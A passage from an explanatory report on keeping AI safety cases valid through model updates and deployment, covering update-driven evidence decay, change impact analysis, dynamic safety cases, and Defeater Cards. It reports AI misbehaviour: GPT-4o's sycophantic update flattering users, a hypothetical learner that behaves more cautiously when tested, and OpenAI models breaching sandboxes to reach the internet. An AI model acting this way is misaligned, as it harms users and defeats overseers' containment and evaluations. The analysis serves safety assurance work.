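According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the method gives useful predictions when prior confidence is above 90 per cent and past use makes up more than a tenth of the total period. Flight tests might provide only 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had completed over 150 million by 2019. So the tests cannot support a claim about the whole life of an aircraft type, but they can support one about the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a critical failure, they support a claim about the next six months with more aircraft, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "bootstrapping".

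An AI developer can also release a model to a few users first and then to more. But the first users are often people the developer has vetted, so the early record may include few attacks like those that come later. Aviation has another advantage. Its rules require that no single fault cause a catastrophic failure, so a fault has a good chance of causing a lesser incident first, which engineers can investigate. Nobody knows whether a lesser incident would come before an AI catastrophe.

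### What could justify the prior

Prior confidence can save a great deal of testing. Early regulators of nuclear protection systems, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe them, seem to have assumed that the software was faulty. They typically required enough random tests to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the regulators had been 90 per cent confident that the system had no critical fault, they could have accepted a failure rate of one in 100 for a faulty system, because

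0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

That would have taken only about 300 tests. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this simplifies the mathematics, but it shows why the source of the 90 per cent matters.

Confidence in conventional software comes from precise requirements, careful development, code inspection and sometimes mathematical proof. Even this confidence is hard to express as a number. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to check the theory that connects confidence in fault-free software with predictions of failure-free operation. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2022 that general methods for calculating confidence in a safety case may struggle to reach 90 per cent, and they expected the final decision to rest on human judgement of the whole case. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) proposes another calculation,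 based on how an argument breaks down its claims.

Trained models lack most of these grounds for confidence. In their paper on the dependability of AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that conventional assurance requires engineers to understand the behaviour of critical components almost completely, which they consider infeasible for AI and machine learning. A language model also usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it may have some chance, however small, of producing almost any text. This makes it hard to claim that the model has no faults when the text itself is the harm.

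Bloomfield and Rushby mention a weaker claim that suits such a model better: that the system is "quasi fault-free", meaning it either has no critical fault or has one with only a minuscule chance of causing a failure. But the developer would need a reason to believe that the chance is minuscule, and the 3/*n* rule applies again if that reason comes from testing.

A regulator could base a prior on the track record of similar safety cases without completely understanding the model. To be 95 per cent confident that at least nine in ten such cases are correct, the regulator would need 29 independent cases that had all proved correct, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. The regulator would also need good evidence that they were correct, since a model with an incorrect safety case may not have failed yet. Frontier models differ so much in their abilities and safeguards that 29 comparable ones would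 be hard to find.

If a model is far from being able to cause a harm, an inability argument could provide a high prior, but that prior would inherit any doubts about elicitation. A prior that comes from a safety case can be no stronger than the case, which an unlisted defeater might overturn. Conservative Bayesian inference needs the result of the search for doubts as its starting point, so it cannot replace that search.

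Barrett and colleagues allow that Assurance 2.0 may be useful for comparing AI safety cases even if it cannot give an absolute probability that the main claim is true. A developer could use such comparisons to choose the safer of two designs, but conservative Bayesian inference requires a numerical value for *c*.

Engineers could instead base the prior on something simpler than the model. In their paper on AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding AI components with simpler systems, so that safety depends less on the AI. Engineers could reasonably be very confident in a simple check, such as one that blocks payments to unapproved accounts, but they have no equally simple guard against harmful text.

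Aircraft control systems also tolerate some errors, which Bloomfield and Rushby offer as one reason why aircraft have been safer than conservative calculations imply. The systems recalculate their commands many times a second, so a brief error may disappear in the next few cycles, and redundant components often mask small defects. There are exceptions, such as a software defect that upset an Airbus A330 in flight. By contrast, a chatbot's user may act on a harmful answer before anything corrects it.

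### What a new model inherits

When a developer replaces a model, most of the available experience is with the old one. Bloomfield and Rushby list alternatives to claiming that a system is free of faults, including the claim that a new system is no worse than the old one. If the developer can justify that claim, the old model's record also supports the new model.

Suppose that the old model's record gives a 97 per cent chance of a year without a critical failure, and that the new model has an 80 per cent chance of being no worse. If these judgements are independent, the developer can rely on a chance of only

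0.97 × 0.80 ≈ 0.78.

A new model that is worse in some respect might still be safe, but the old record gives no assurance of that. A longer record with the old model could raise the 97 per cent a little. To raise it much, the developer needs better evidence about the difference between the models.

Such evidence is hard to obtain even for a small change to ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this can make the program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A programmer can see which lines of code have changed, but retraining can alter billions of numbers in a model, and nobody can tell from them which behaviours have stayed the same.

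The old model may also have a clean record because it was less capable. If criminals did not use it for a major cyberattack because it was bad at hacking, its record would be clean whether or not the new model is dangerous. The record then has no more weight as evidence than the outdated validation of Bloomfield and Rushby's test oracle.

Past failures are often more useful to a developer than past successes. If users persuaded the old model to give dangerous advice, testers can try the same approach and variations of it on the new one. Records of user requests can also show which uses the original safety case left out. This experience helps the developer find doubts about the new model, but it cannot show that all of them have been found.

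Some parts of a system may stay the same when the model changes. If a check on payments has worked for three years, its record still counts as evidence when the developer connects a new model to it. But the developer has to show that the new model cannot interfere with the check in ways the old one could not.

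## Model updates that reopen settled doubts

A safety case covers one version of a system in one setting. Developers keep changing both, and each change can outdate evidence that reviewers have already accepted. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in traditional engineering, a validated argument largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. For AI, the next change may be weeks away, and the organisation that relies on the argument may not control it. For example, a hospital that uses another company's model to draft discharge letters may not hear about an update.

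### What can change under a finished safety case

The cyber inability case shows that different changes affect an argument in very different ways. The "weights" in the table are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| What changes | Claims in the cyber case to check again |
|---|---|
| Weights | All test results; that evaluators brought out the model's full ability; that it is not underperforming on purpose |
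| System instructions | That evaluators tried instructions at least as effective as the new ones |
| Tools | That the test set-up matches what attackers can use; the test results; the list of risk models, if a tool opens up new targets |
| Memory | That single test sessions are realistic, now that an attacker can spread the work over many; that monitors would notice such an attack |
| Safeguards | That monitoring and the emergency protocol still work against novel attacks |
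| Access | That evaluators had as large a budget and as much freedom to fine-tune as attackers; that the developer can take the system offline |
| Users | The list of attackers and targets; the estimates of how well people at each skill level perform |

New weights affect the most claims, while weaker safeguards affect the fewest because the argument about conventional attacks already assumes no safeguards. No change affects the claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover all cyberattacks, because Goemans and colleagues define novel attacks as any that are not conventional.

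Access can change without any change to the model. If a developer publishes the weights, people can copy them, and the developer can no longer keep a promise to take the system offline. A lower price also widens access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), charged developers 20 per cent less per token than for the previous Astra. The same money buys 25 per cent more tokens. The new model also needs fewer tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that it beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If the cost of hacking fell as much, an attacker with a fixed budget could make three times as many attempts.

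### Change impact analysis

Engineers use change impact analysis to work out which parts of a safety case a change has affected. Traditionally they do it by hand, going through the argument and asking whether each piece of evidence still supports its claim. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose automating part of this. Each piece of evidence carries a list of the documents and components that went into it, with their version numbers. If the list includes component *a* at version *v*ᵢ, and the current version is *v*, the evidence is out of date whenever

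*v* > *v*ᵢ.

Jaradat and Graydon's example is software that estimates how much fuel a heavy lorry has left. If the tank runs empty, the engine stops and the driver loses power to the steering and brakes. The software runs as five separate threads, and engineers have checked mathematically that these cannot get stuck waiting for one another. If someone simplifies the design by moving the work of one thread into another, the design becomes version 1.1. Because the check used an older version, a tool could flag the check for repeating. With more information about where each input came from, the tool could also follow longer chains, such as from a test of how long a component lasts, to an analysis of how the component can fail, to an analysis of the whole system. Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tested the tool.

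Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to machine learning in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*. They tag the parts of the argument and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that a query can find the evidence a change has invalidated. Their example is a camera-based emergency brake for a factory vehicle.

The method saves work when it can separate what a change affects from what it doesn't. Moving a task between threads doesn't affect how long the fuel sensor lasts, so engineers can keep the evidence about the sensor. In the cyber case, every test result depends on the weights, and any further training produces a new version of them, so the tool flags every result. The flags are correct but not much help, because they don't show the developer which results are likely to have changed.

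The developer could narrow the list only by examining the parts of the model separately, which nobody can yet do reliably because one set of weights produces all of its behaviour. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) assumes that normal engineering procedures are adequate for changes to conventional components, but says a changed machine-learning component will almost certainly need extra checks for unintended behaviour.

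Rerunning all the tests is feasible when software can run and score them. Other evidence takes people's time. In the cyber case, for example, evaluators have to search again for the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that suit the new model. Version numbers also cannot help when an update introduces a behaviour that nobody has written a claim about, because the safety case has no claim or test result for that behaviour to mark as out of date.

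### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of an update that went wrong in this way. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

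This was a routine change. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each update, OpenAI typically tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them in a single model. The training includes reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score highly. The balance between the signals shapes the model's behaviour.

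The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The model's memory of a user also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the failure to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

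The updated model went through several kinds of check before its release:

- Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally gave good results.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
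- Experts who spent time talking to the model had a mixed reaction, and some of them thought that its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the approval process. The expert testers had no explicit instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

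OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished by the next day. It watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The failure involved a known doubt, since OpenAI was aware of sycophancy but had never made its absence a condition of release. Change impact analysis would not have helped much, because OpenAI had already tested the new model and the analysis would not have added the missing test. Testing the adjustments separately was falsely reassuring, because the trouble seems to have come from combining them. Ten adjustments allow 1,024 possible combinations, including the one that makes no change. A developer only has to test the combination it releases,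 but it cannot assume that the combination will perform well because each adjustment did so alone.

The quick recovery depended on users seeing the behaviour and complaining about it, and on OpenAI still having the old version on its own servers. An update that made a model slightly better at helping with cyberattacks would probably draw no complaints. The explanation of the cause is also OpenAI's own, and it came within days of the event. Even so, the company listed "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among its lessons. It began adding sycophancy tests to its approval process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

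### Reviews take longer than releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed, and then GPT-6 Astra, whose rollout began on 3 September 2026, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported. That makes five intervals in 266 days, and

266 / 5 ≈ 53 days.

GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days later, which raises the average to 57 days. That average covers only the leading models. OpenAI also lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 7 October it began rolling out GPT-6 globally in ChatGPT with a new interface, which also changed the users and the setting.

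The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took three months. With an average of 53 days between models, a three-month review that began on a release day would end after the next model had come out and about two weeks before the one after that. The comparison mixes two companies, but the DeepMind review did arrive late. By the date of Barrett and colleagues' preprint, 23 April 2026, Google had moved on from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model.

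Part of the delay was avoidable. The six reviewers worked about one day a week, and the same people working full-time could have done four person-months of work in about three weeks. Some of their findings, such as the objection that an AI system might cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, apply just as well to Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors. But their judgement of its test results covers only that model, so a decision about a new model needs new results.

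### How long a safety case stays valid

If a safety case will go out of date, its developer can at least specify when. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain the period for which a safety case is valid and a justification for it. They were responding to the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, later models developed before the next regular test will stay below the level that the threshold is meant to warn of.

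This is reasonable only if the alert threshold is low enough to allow for all the progress between tests. Progress can be large even when the version number changes little. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than three months earlier without that rating. OpenAI uses different thresholds from DeepMind, and it tested the new model before assigning the rating, so this example illustrates the risk rather than a failure.

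A capability buffer gives one way to justify a period of validity. Suppose that the buffer is a factor of *B* in effective training computation, and that better prompts, tools and fine-tuning double what people can get out of the model every *D* months. The buffer then lasts

*T* = *D* log₂ *B*

months. With a buffer of 10x and a doubling time of four months, *T* is about 13 months. If the doubling time is really two months, *T* is less than seven. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the doubling time for dangerous abilities well enough to rely on it. The formula also assumes that the weights stay the same. An update could use up the whole buffer in a day, so a safety case needs an expiry date for gradual change and a separate rule for updates.

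*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* develops such a rule using a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. The main safety claim is valid for three months. One recorded doubt is that a more capable version of the agent might arrive within that time, and that checks that were adequate on the first day might no longer catch what it can do.

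To handle updates, RobotCorp ties the claim to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated its evaluation. RobotCorp therefore keeps the claim up to date throughout the three months rather than assuming that nothing will change. It also designs its checks for an opponent who writes code at least as well as its best reviewer, which leaves some room for the agent to improve.

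This design is sound, but if an evaluation took three weeks and a new model arrived every 53 days, the agent would be unable to add code about 40 per cent of the time. RobotCorp would be under pressure to skip updates or shorten the evaluation. The rule also works only if RobotCorp knows about every change to the model, which belongs to another company. Suspending the agent also does nothing about code in robots that customers have already bought. For those, the paper relies on recalls, physical limits built into the robots and an audit of past versions. The evidence that any of this works is still marked "to be gathered".

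### Systems that learn during deployment

All these rules depend on there being a version to name. Today's language models generally keep the same weights between updates, so the model that evaluators test can be the one people use. A model that learned continually would change its weights as people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the difference with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever someone accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions.

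Suppose that CodeBot passes its safety tests and then works for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and many of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose. Because giving way tends to please people, CodeBot learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests. Nobody has attacked CodeBot or decided to update it, but the original test results no longer describe the current model.

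Current systems that store notes about their users can delete a harmful note, but there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern once a model has learned it in its weights. New learning could also overwrite the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, because that training is stored in the same weights.

Change impact analysis would be useless for a model that keeps learning from its conversations, since each one could create a new version and put all the evidence out of date. Constant testing might teach the model how to pass the tests. One proposal is to require a new evaluation whenever the model has drifted too far from the version that evaluators tested, but somebody would have to decide how to measure that drift. The GPT-4o update suggests that the amount of retraining is a poor guide, and a measure based on behaviour would detect changes only in the behaviours it includes.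 Another proposal is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but the methods for studying such mechanisms mostly rely on the model staying the same.

According to the article, continual learning at the scale of frontier models was still some way off in January 2026. It has obvious commercial appeal, though, because a model with fixed weights can keep making the same mistake on a customer's code however often the customer corrects it.

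### Reusing the old argument

A developer might reply that most of a safety case still applies after an update. The cyber case contains a list of risk models, a choice of test tasks, estimates of human skill and plans for emergencies, and none of these refers to the weights. On this view, reviewers only have to examine what changed in the new version.

The reply is right for some systems. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case for the part of an automated vehicle that interprets sensor data. Engineers may retrain this component often, as they find useful new examples. The argument's structure depends on the task, such as detecting pedestrians, not on the component that performs it. After retraining, the engineers test the new component on the same data and recalculate the limits on its errors, which automatically feed into the higher-level claims. The effect of the change is contained,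 even though nobody can say what each weight does.

This works because the task stays the same and the engineers know beforehand which errors matter. The test data also have to represent the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The hospital's letter-drafting tool could meet similar requirements, so its safety team could keep its list of harms and test each new model on the same patient records. But people can do new things with a public chatbot whenever it improves, so an update can add to the list of harms as well as change the results. For example, the developer may have set aside a risk model as too difficult, and an update may make it realistic.

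Comparing versions also needs care. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that a system is still safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed a proper procedure for the change, that safety tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version, and that measurements taken during use stay within preset limits. Their case study tried out a different pattern, so this one is still only an outline.

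The test for a significant decline is too easy to pass. Suppose the old version complied with 10 out of 1,000 dangerous requests and the new one complies with 16. The increase is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.6. It is not statistically significant, so the new version passes, although its failure rate may have more than doubled. Running fewer tests would make passing even easier. A better test would fix the largest acceptable increase in advance and require strong evidence that the real increase is smaller. With a limit of half a percentage point, the new version would fail. Lee and colleagues use this stricter standard, called non-inferiority, when they compare an AI system with the people or software it replaces.

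Small declines can also accumulate. Seven updates in a year, each raising the failure rate by half a point, could add 3.5 points without any of them breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor would prevent this.

Similar training is weak evidence of similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes these two cheaper models as built with methods similar to GPT-6 Astra's. If tests show that they are less capable than Astra at every relevant task, an inability argument that holds for Astra should also hold for them. An argument that they behave well still needs its own evidence. Playtech notes that OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems, even though it was an update to a model already on the market. The company found those problems by testing the new version and could not have inferred them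 from the old one.

A safety case that reuses an argument also inherits its faults. RobotCorp's safety case at first borrowed an assumption from DeepMind's: oversight that works for human employees would also work for an AI agent. Ten doubts applied to the oversight argument, several of them from the outside review of DeepMind's case. The assumption was not quantified and no measurement could test it, so the revised case replaced it with a claim about the share of harmful changes that the checks must catch. Four of the ten doubts then no longer applied, because they were about whether a human reviewer could outwit the agent.

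Developers can therefore reuse a claim if the update changes nothing the claim depends on, or if they can repeat a test known to cover the failures that matter. The first condition suits an independent check on payments, and the second suits a pedestrian detector. Customers who build on someone else's model need the original argument before they can reuse any of it, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases for this purpose.

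## How the search continues after deployment

Developers who cannot finish the search for doubts before release can keep searching while people use the system. When they find a doubt that matters, they revise the safety case or the system. Most methods for doing this come from industries older than frontier AI.

### From living documents to dynamic safety cases

Engineers often describe a safety case as a living document, meaning its owner has to keep it accurate for as long as the system runs. British offshore regulations, for example, require operators to review their safety cases thoroughly at least every five years. That interval may suit an oil platform, which changes slowly, but a safety case can become inaccurate between reviews without anyone noticing.

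Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed a remedy in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. A dynamic safety case connects the written argument to data from the running system. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points, analyse how new data affect their confidence, and respond. Rules of the form

condition → action

can automate part of the response. For example, a drone's safety case might assume light air traffic. If traffic exceeds the assumed level, a rule can flag every claim that depends on the assumption and ask an engineer to examine the evidence. The paper was short and set out an idea, not a finished tool.

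Koopman's work on self-driving cars suggests monitoring safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. The average length of a taxi journey isn't a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. But suppose the safety case claims that the cars pass too close to a pedestrian at most once in a million kilometres. If they do so five times in the first million, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt. The engineers can then correct the problem before there is an accident.

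The threshold has to allow for chance. Imagine that a chatbot's developer confirms an average of five cases a week in which the model gave help with hacking that it should have refused, and that the safety case accepts this rate. If the cases are independent, the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of eleven or more in an ordinary week is

1 − Σ e⁻⁵ 5ᵏ/*k*! ≈ 0.014,

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 10. A trigger set at eleven would go off by chance about 0.7 times a year, which is tolerable. But a developer with 100 such indicators would have about 71 false alarms a year. If the true rate doubled to ten a week, the trigger would go off in only about 42 per cent of weeks. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

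Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They combined safety performance indicators with arguments that software can partly check, and demonstrated the approach on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

### The revision procedure

A developer can start the following procedure before release and repeat it for as long as people use the system.

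1. **Link each claim to something observable.** A test score can stand for the claim that a model lacks a skill. The time taken in the latest emergency drill can stand for the claim that staff can take the model offline quickly. If nothing observable corresponds to a claim, a named person should review it on a fixed date.
2. **Set limits and triggers.** The limit is the value at which the claim fails. The trigger should come earlier, to leave time for a review. A trigger can also be an event, such as a price cut, a new version or an incident at another company. The developer should fix both before release, when there is less temptation to explain away a bad result.
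3. **Collect reports.** Users, employees, outside researchers and accident investigators will notice things that the indicators don't measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in the EU and California, lists automated monitoring, staff, support tickets, regulators, the press and activity outside OpenAI's own platform as possible sources.
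4. **Record each new doubt.** The record should include doubts that the developer rejects, along with the reasons, because a later change may make them credible.
5. **Find the claims affected.** Reviewers can use change impact analysis for this, and should also look for other places where the argument makes the same assumption.
6. **Revise the argument, change the system or withdraw it.** Any change can introduce doubts of its own, so the developer then returns to the first step.

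OpenAI went through something like the later steps in 2026, although its models were in research rather than public use. In July, its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes (closed test environments) alone to contain highly capable models. It rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation and no live internet access for frontier training. In safety-case terms, the incident defeated a claim about containment, and OpenAI responded by changing the system.

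In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had learned from the first incident that containment could fail, but couldn't tell from it where the next gap would be.

### A new tool in the cyber case

The cyber inability case, with invented numbers, shows how the procedure would work for a deployed model. Evaluators have 100 proxy tasks and estimate that a cybersecurity apprentice would solve 50. To be cautious, they set the danger threshold at 40 per cent. At release, the model solves 20 tasks.

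If the tasks are a random sample of the relevant kind, the evaluators can calculate how far the model's true success rate might be from its score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the upper end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 20 tasks out of 100, this gives about 29 per cent, well below the threshold. For 30 tasks it gives 39.6 per cent, and for 31 tasks 40.6 per cent. The evaluators therefore set the trigger at 31, the lowest score at which they could no longer be confident that the model was below the threshold.

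Four months later, a researcher publishes a free tool that lets language models run a program one step at a time and inspect its memory. A user tells the developer about it. The evaluators repeat the tests with the tool, and the model solves 36 tasks, which sets off the trigger. The interval now runs from about 27 to 46 per cent.

The developer records the new doubt, that the original tests used a weaker set-up than attackers now have, and works out which claims it affects:

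- The model may have reached the danger threshold on the easiest risk models.
- The harder risk models, which the developer had set aside, now need tests of their own.
- The evaluators had claimed to bring out the model's best performance. That was untrue for the new conditions, and a few days with the tool may not have been enough to make it true again.
- The monitors that look for novel attacks may fail to recognise one if the tool breaks it into small, ordinary-looking requests.

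The emergency protocol and the definition of a novel attack don't depend on the tool, so the developer can keep both. If the tool also helps people, the developer may need to revise its estimate of what apprentices can do. But it shouldn't simply raise the threshold to match the new estimate, because a model that solves 36 tasks is no less dangerous when people also improve.

The developer might try to support the inability argument with more tests. If the model still solved 36 per cent of tasks, testing it on about 600 tasks would bring the upper end of the interval just below 40 per cent. That would address the sampling error, but the capability buffer would be almost gone, and the next tool could use up the rest. The developer could instead add safeguards against cyber misuse, but it would then need a different argument. If neither response is good enough, it can restrict the model to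 vetted users or take it offline, unless it has already published the weights.

In this example the procedure works because a user reported the tool and the evaluators had time to test it. Otherwise the score in the safety case would have stayed at 20, which is below the trigger. An indicator based on a test changes only when somebody repeats the test, so the developer needs to retest regularly as well as set a trigger for the score.

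### What a Defeater Card records

The person who finds a doubt may have left the company by the time it matters again. *Defeater Cards* points out that staff turnover and lost expertise make it hard to revisit old reasoning. Gohar, Hunter and their colleagues reviewed 46 papers and identified sixteen things that a record of a doubt should include, grouped under six questions. A card for the new hacking tool might contain these entries.

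| Question | What the card records | Entry in the cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The doubt, and how somebody found it | The tests lacked a tool that attackers can use; a user reported it |
| When? | The version, the stage and the triggering event | Four months after release, when a researcher published the tool |
| Who? | The contributors and their expertise | The user, two cyber evaluators and an outside reviewer |
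| Where? | The part of the system affected and the setting | Any access that lets users connect their own tools |
| Why? | The reasoning, assumptions, severity and likelihood | The score rose from 20 to 36, and the interval includes the threshold |
| How? | The response and its limits, monitoring, triggers for another review, and remaining risk | Restrict access; retest each month and whenever a similar tool appears; other tools may do better |

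The card also keeps the objections and replies from the discussion. These matter most when reviewers reject a doubt. Suppose they dismissed the doubt about the tool because the model could not use it reliably. If the next model can, its reviewers will find the old doubt on the card and see that the reason for dismissing it no longer applies. *Defeater Cards* proposes reusing cards across versions of a product, and there is a published open collection to start from.

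There is little evidence yet on how well the cards work. Their creators tried them on two physical systems and left wider trials, including studies with users, for later. A card could help a developer remember and examine a known doubt, but nobody has shown that filling one in helps people find more doubts. Cards also take time to fill in, and a frontier developer with a new model every two months might have hundreds of them to complete.

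### Changes that no trigger covers

*Defeater Cards* also criticises methods that automatically monitor a system and prompt updates to its safety case. These methods need predefined triggers and don't deal with changes in context.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters. Its safety team monitors the share of drafts with a wrong dose and sets a trigger at 1 per cent. The rate stays at 0.5 per cent all year, but the hospital becomes short of staff and doctors start approving letters without reading them. Errors that they used to correct now reach patients. The safety case has failed, even though neither the model nor the error rate in its drafts has changed.

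The same could happen in the cyber case if water companies connected old control equipment to the internet. A model with an unchanged test score could then help an attacker do much more damage. The developer could add a trigger for either change once somebody thought of it, but the list of possible changes in the world is no easier to complete than the original list of doubts.

*Defeater Cards* makes this point in one sentence, citing earlier work, and does not test it. The point is still convincing, because an automatic trigger can only respond to what somebody chose to measure. The cards have the same limitation, since somebody also has to foresee what should trigger another review. Their advantage is that they record the setting and assumptions behind a doubt, so a reviewer who reads "a doctor checks every letter" can find out whether that is still true.

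This is a reason to hold some reviews on fixed dates even when every indicator looks normal. Scheduling a conversation with the hospital's doctors twice a year doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular change. Such a review can still miss the change or come months too late.

### Searching with language models

Language models make the search much easier to repeat. CoDefeater, a method from 2024, prompts a model to propose doubts about a safety case, and Rohlinger and colleagues describe its early results as a preliminary success. A model can reread a long safety case after every update or incident, which few human teams have time to do. Viger's experiment with practitioners suggests that models and people each find doubts the other misses.

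Someone still has to decide which suggestions deserve attention. Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate part of this work. Their program converts each doubt and each part of the safety case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these lists to estimate whether the doubt is relevant to the claim it challenges, and then predicts the scores a human reviewer would give.

One doubt about the cruise control was that the car's radar and machine-learning system was a black box, so engineers might not be able to predict its failures. In the reviewers' analysis, this doubt scored full marks for explaining why it mattered, one out of two for what the flaw was, and zero for where it was, because it didn't identify a particular claim. A safety team might still find it useful as a prompt for further analysis.

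The program achieved an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the program's positive classifications that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A perfect classifier scores 1. But Rohlinger and colleagues trained the classifiers on doubts about which the two human reviewers had agreed, which are probably easier to classify. The reviewers' scores were also very uneven, so a program that always gave the cruise-control doubts full marks for why they mattered would have matched the first reviewer on 55 out of 75, or 73 per cent. The result is therefore useful for sorting suggestions, but it gives little evidence about whether a highly rated doubt is true or dangerous.

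The names of two of the program's measures could mislead a reader into thinking the search is finished. "Completeness" measures whether each doubt includes the necessary parts, such as a flaw and a reason, so a list of three well-written doubts could be complete while leaving out everything important. "Novelty" measures how different a doubt is from the ones in a reference list. It can help a team remove duplicates, but it can't show how many doubts are missing from the list.

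A long list of suggestions might seem to show that few doubts remain, especially if several models start repeating one another. Biologists use a similar idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one search finds *n*₁ doubts, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, an estimate of the total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every doubt is equally easy to find. Imagine a safety case with 100 important doubts, of which language models can readily think of 60 and almost never think of the other 40. Two models each find 48 of the 60, with 38 in common. Together they have found 58, and the formula gives

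48 × 48 / 38 ≈ 61.

The developer would conclude that about three doubts remained, when there were 42. Adding more models with the same blind spots would make the list look even closer to complete. Shared blind spots are a serious possibility because many language models learn from similar text, which contains little about failures that nobody has yet experienced.

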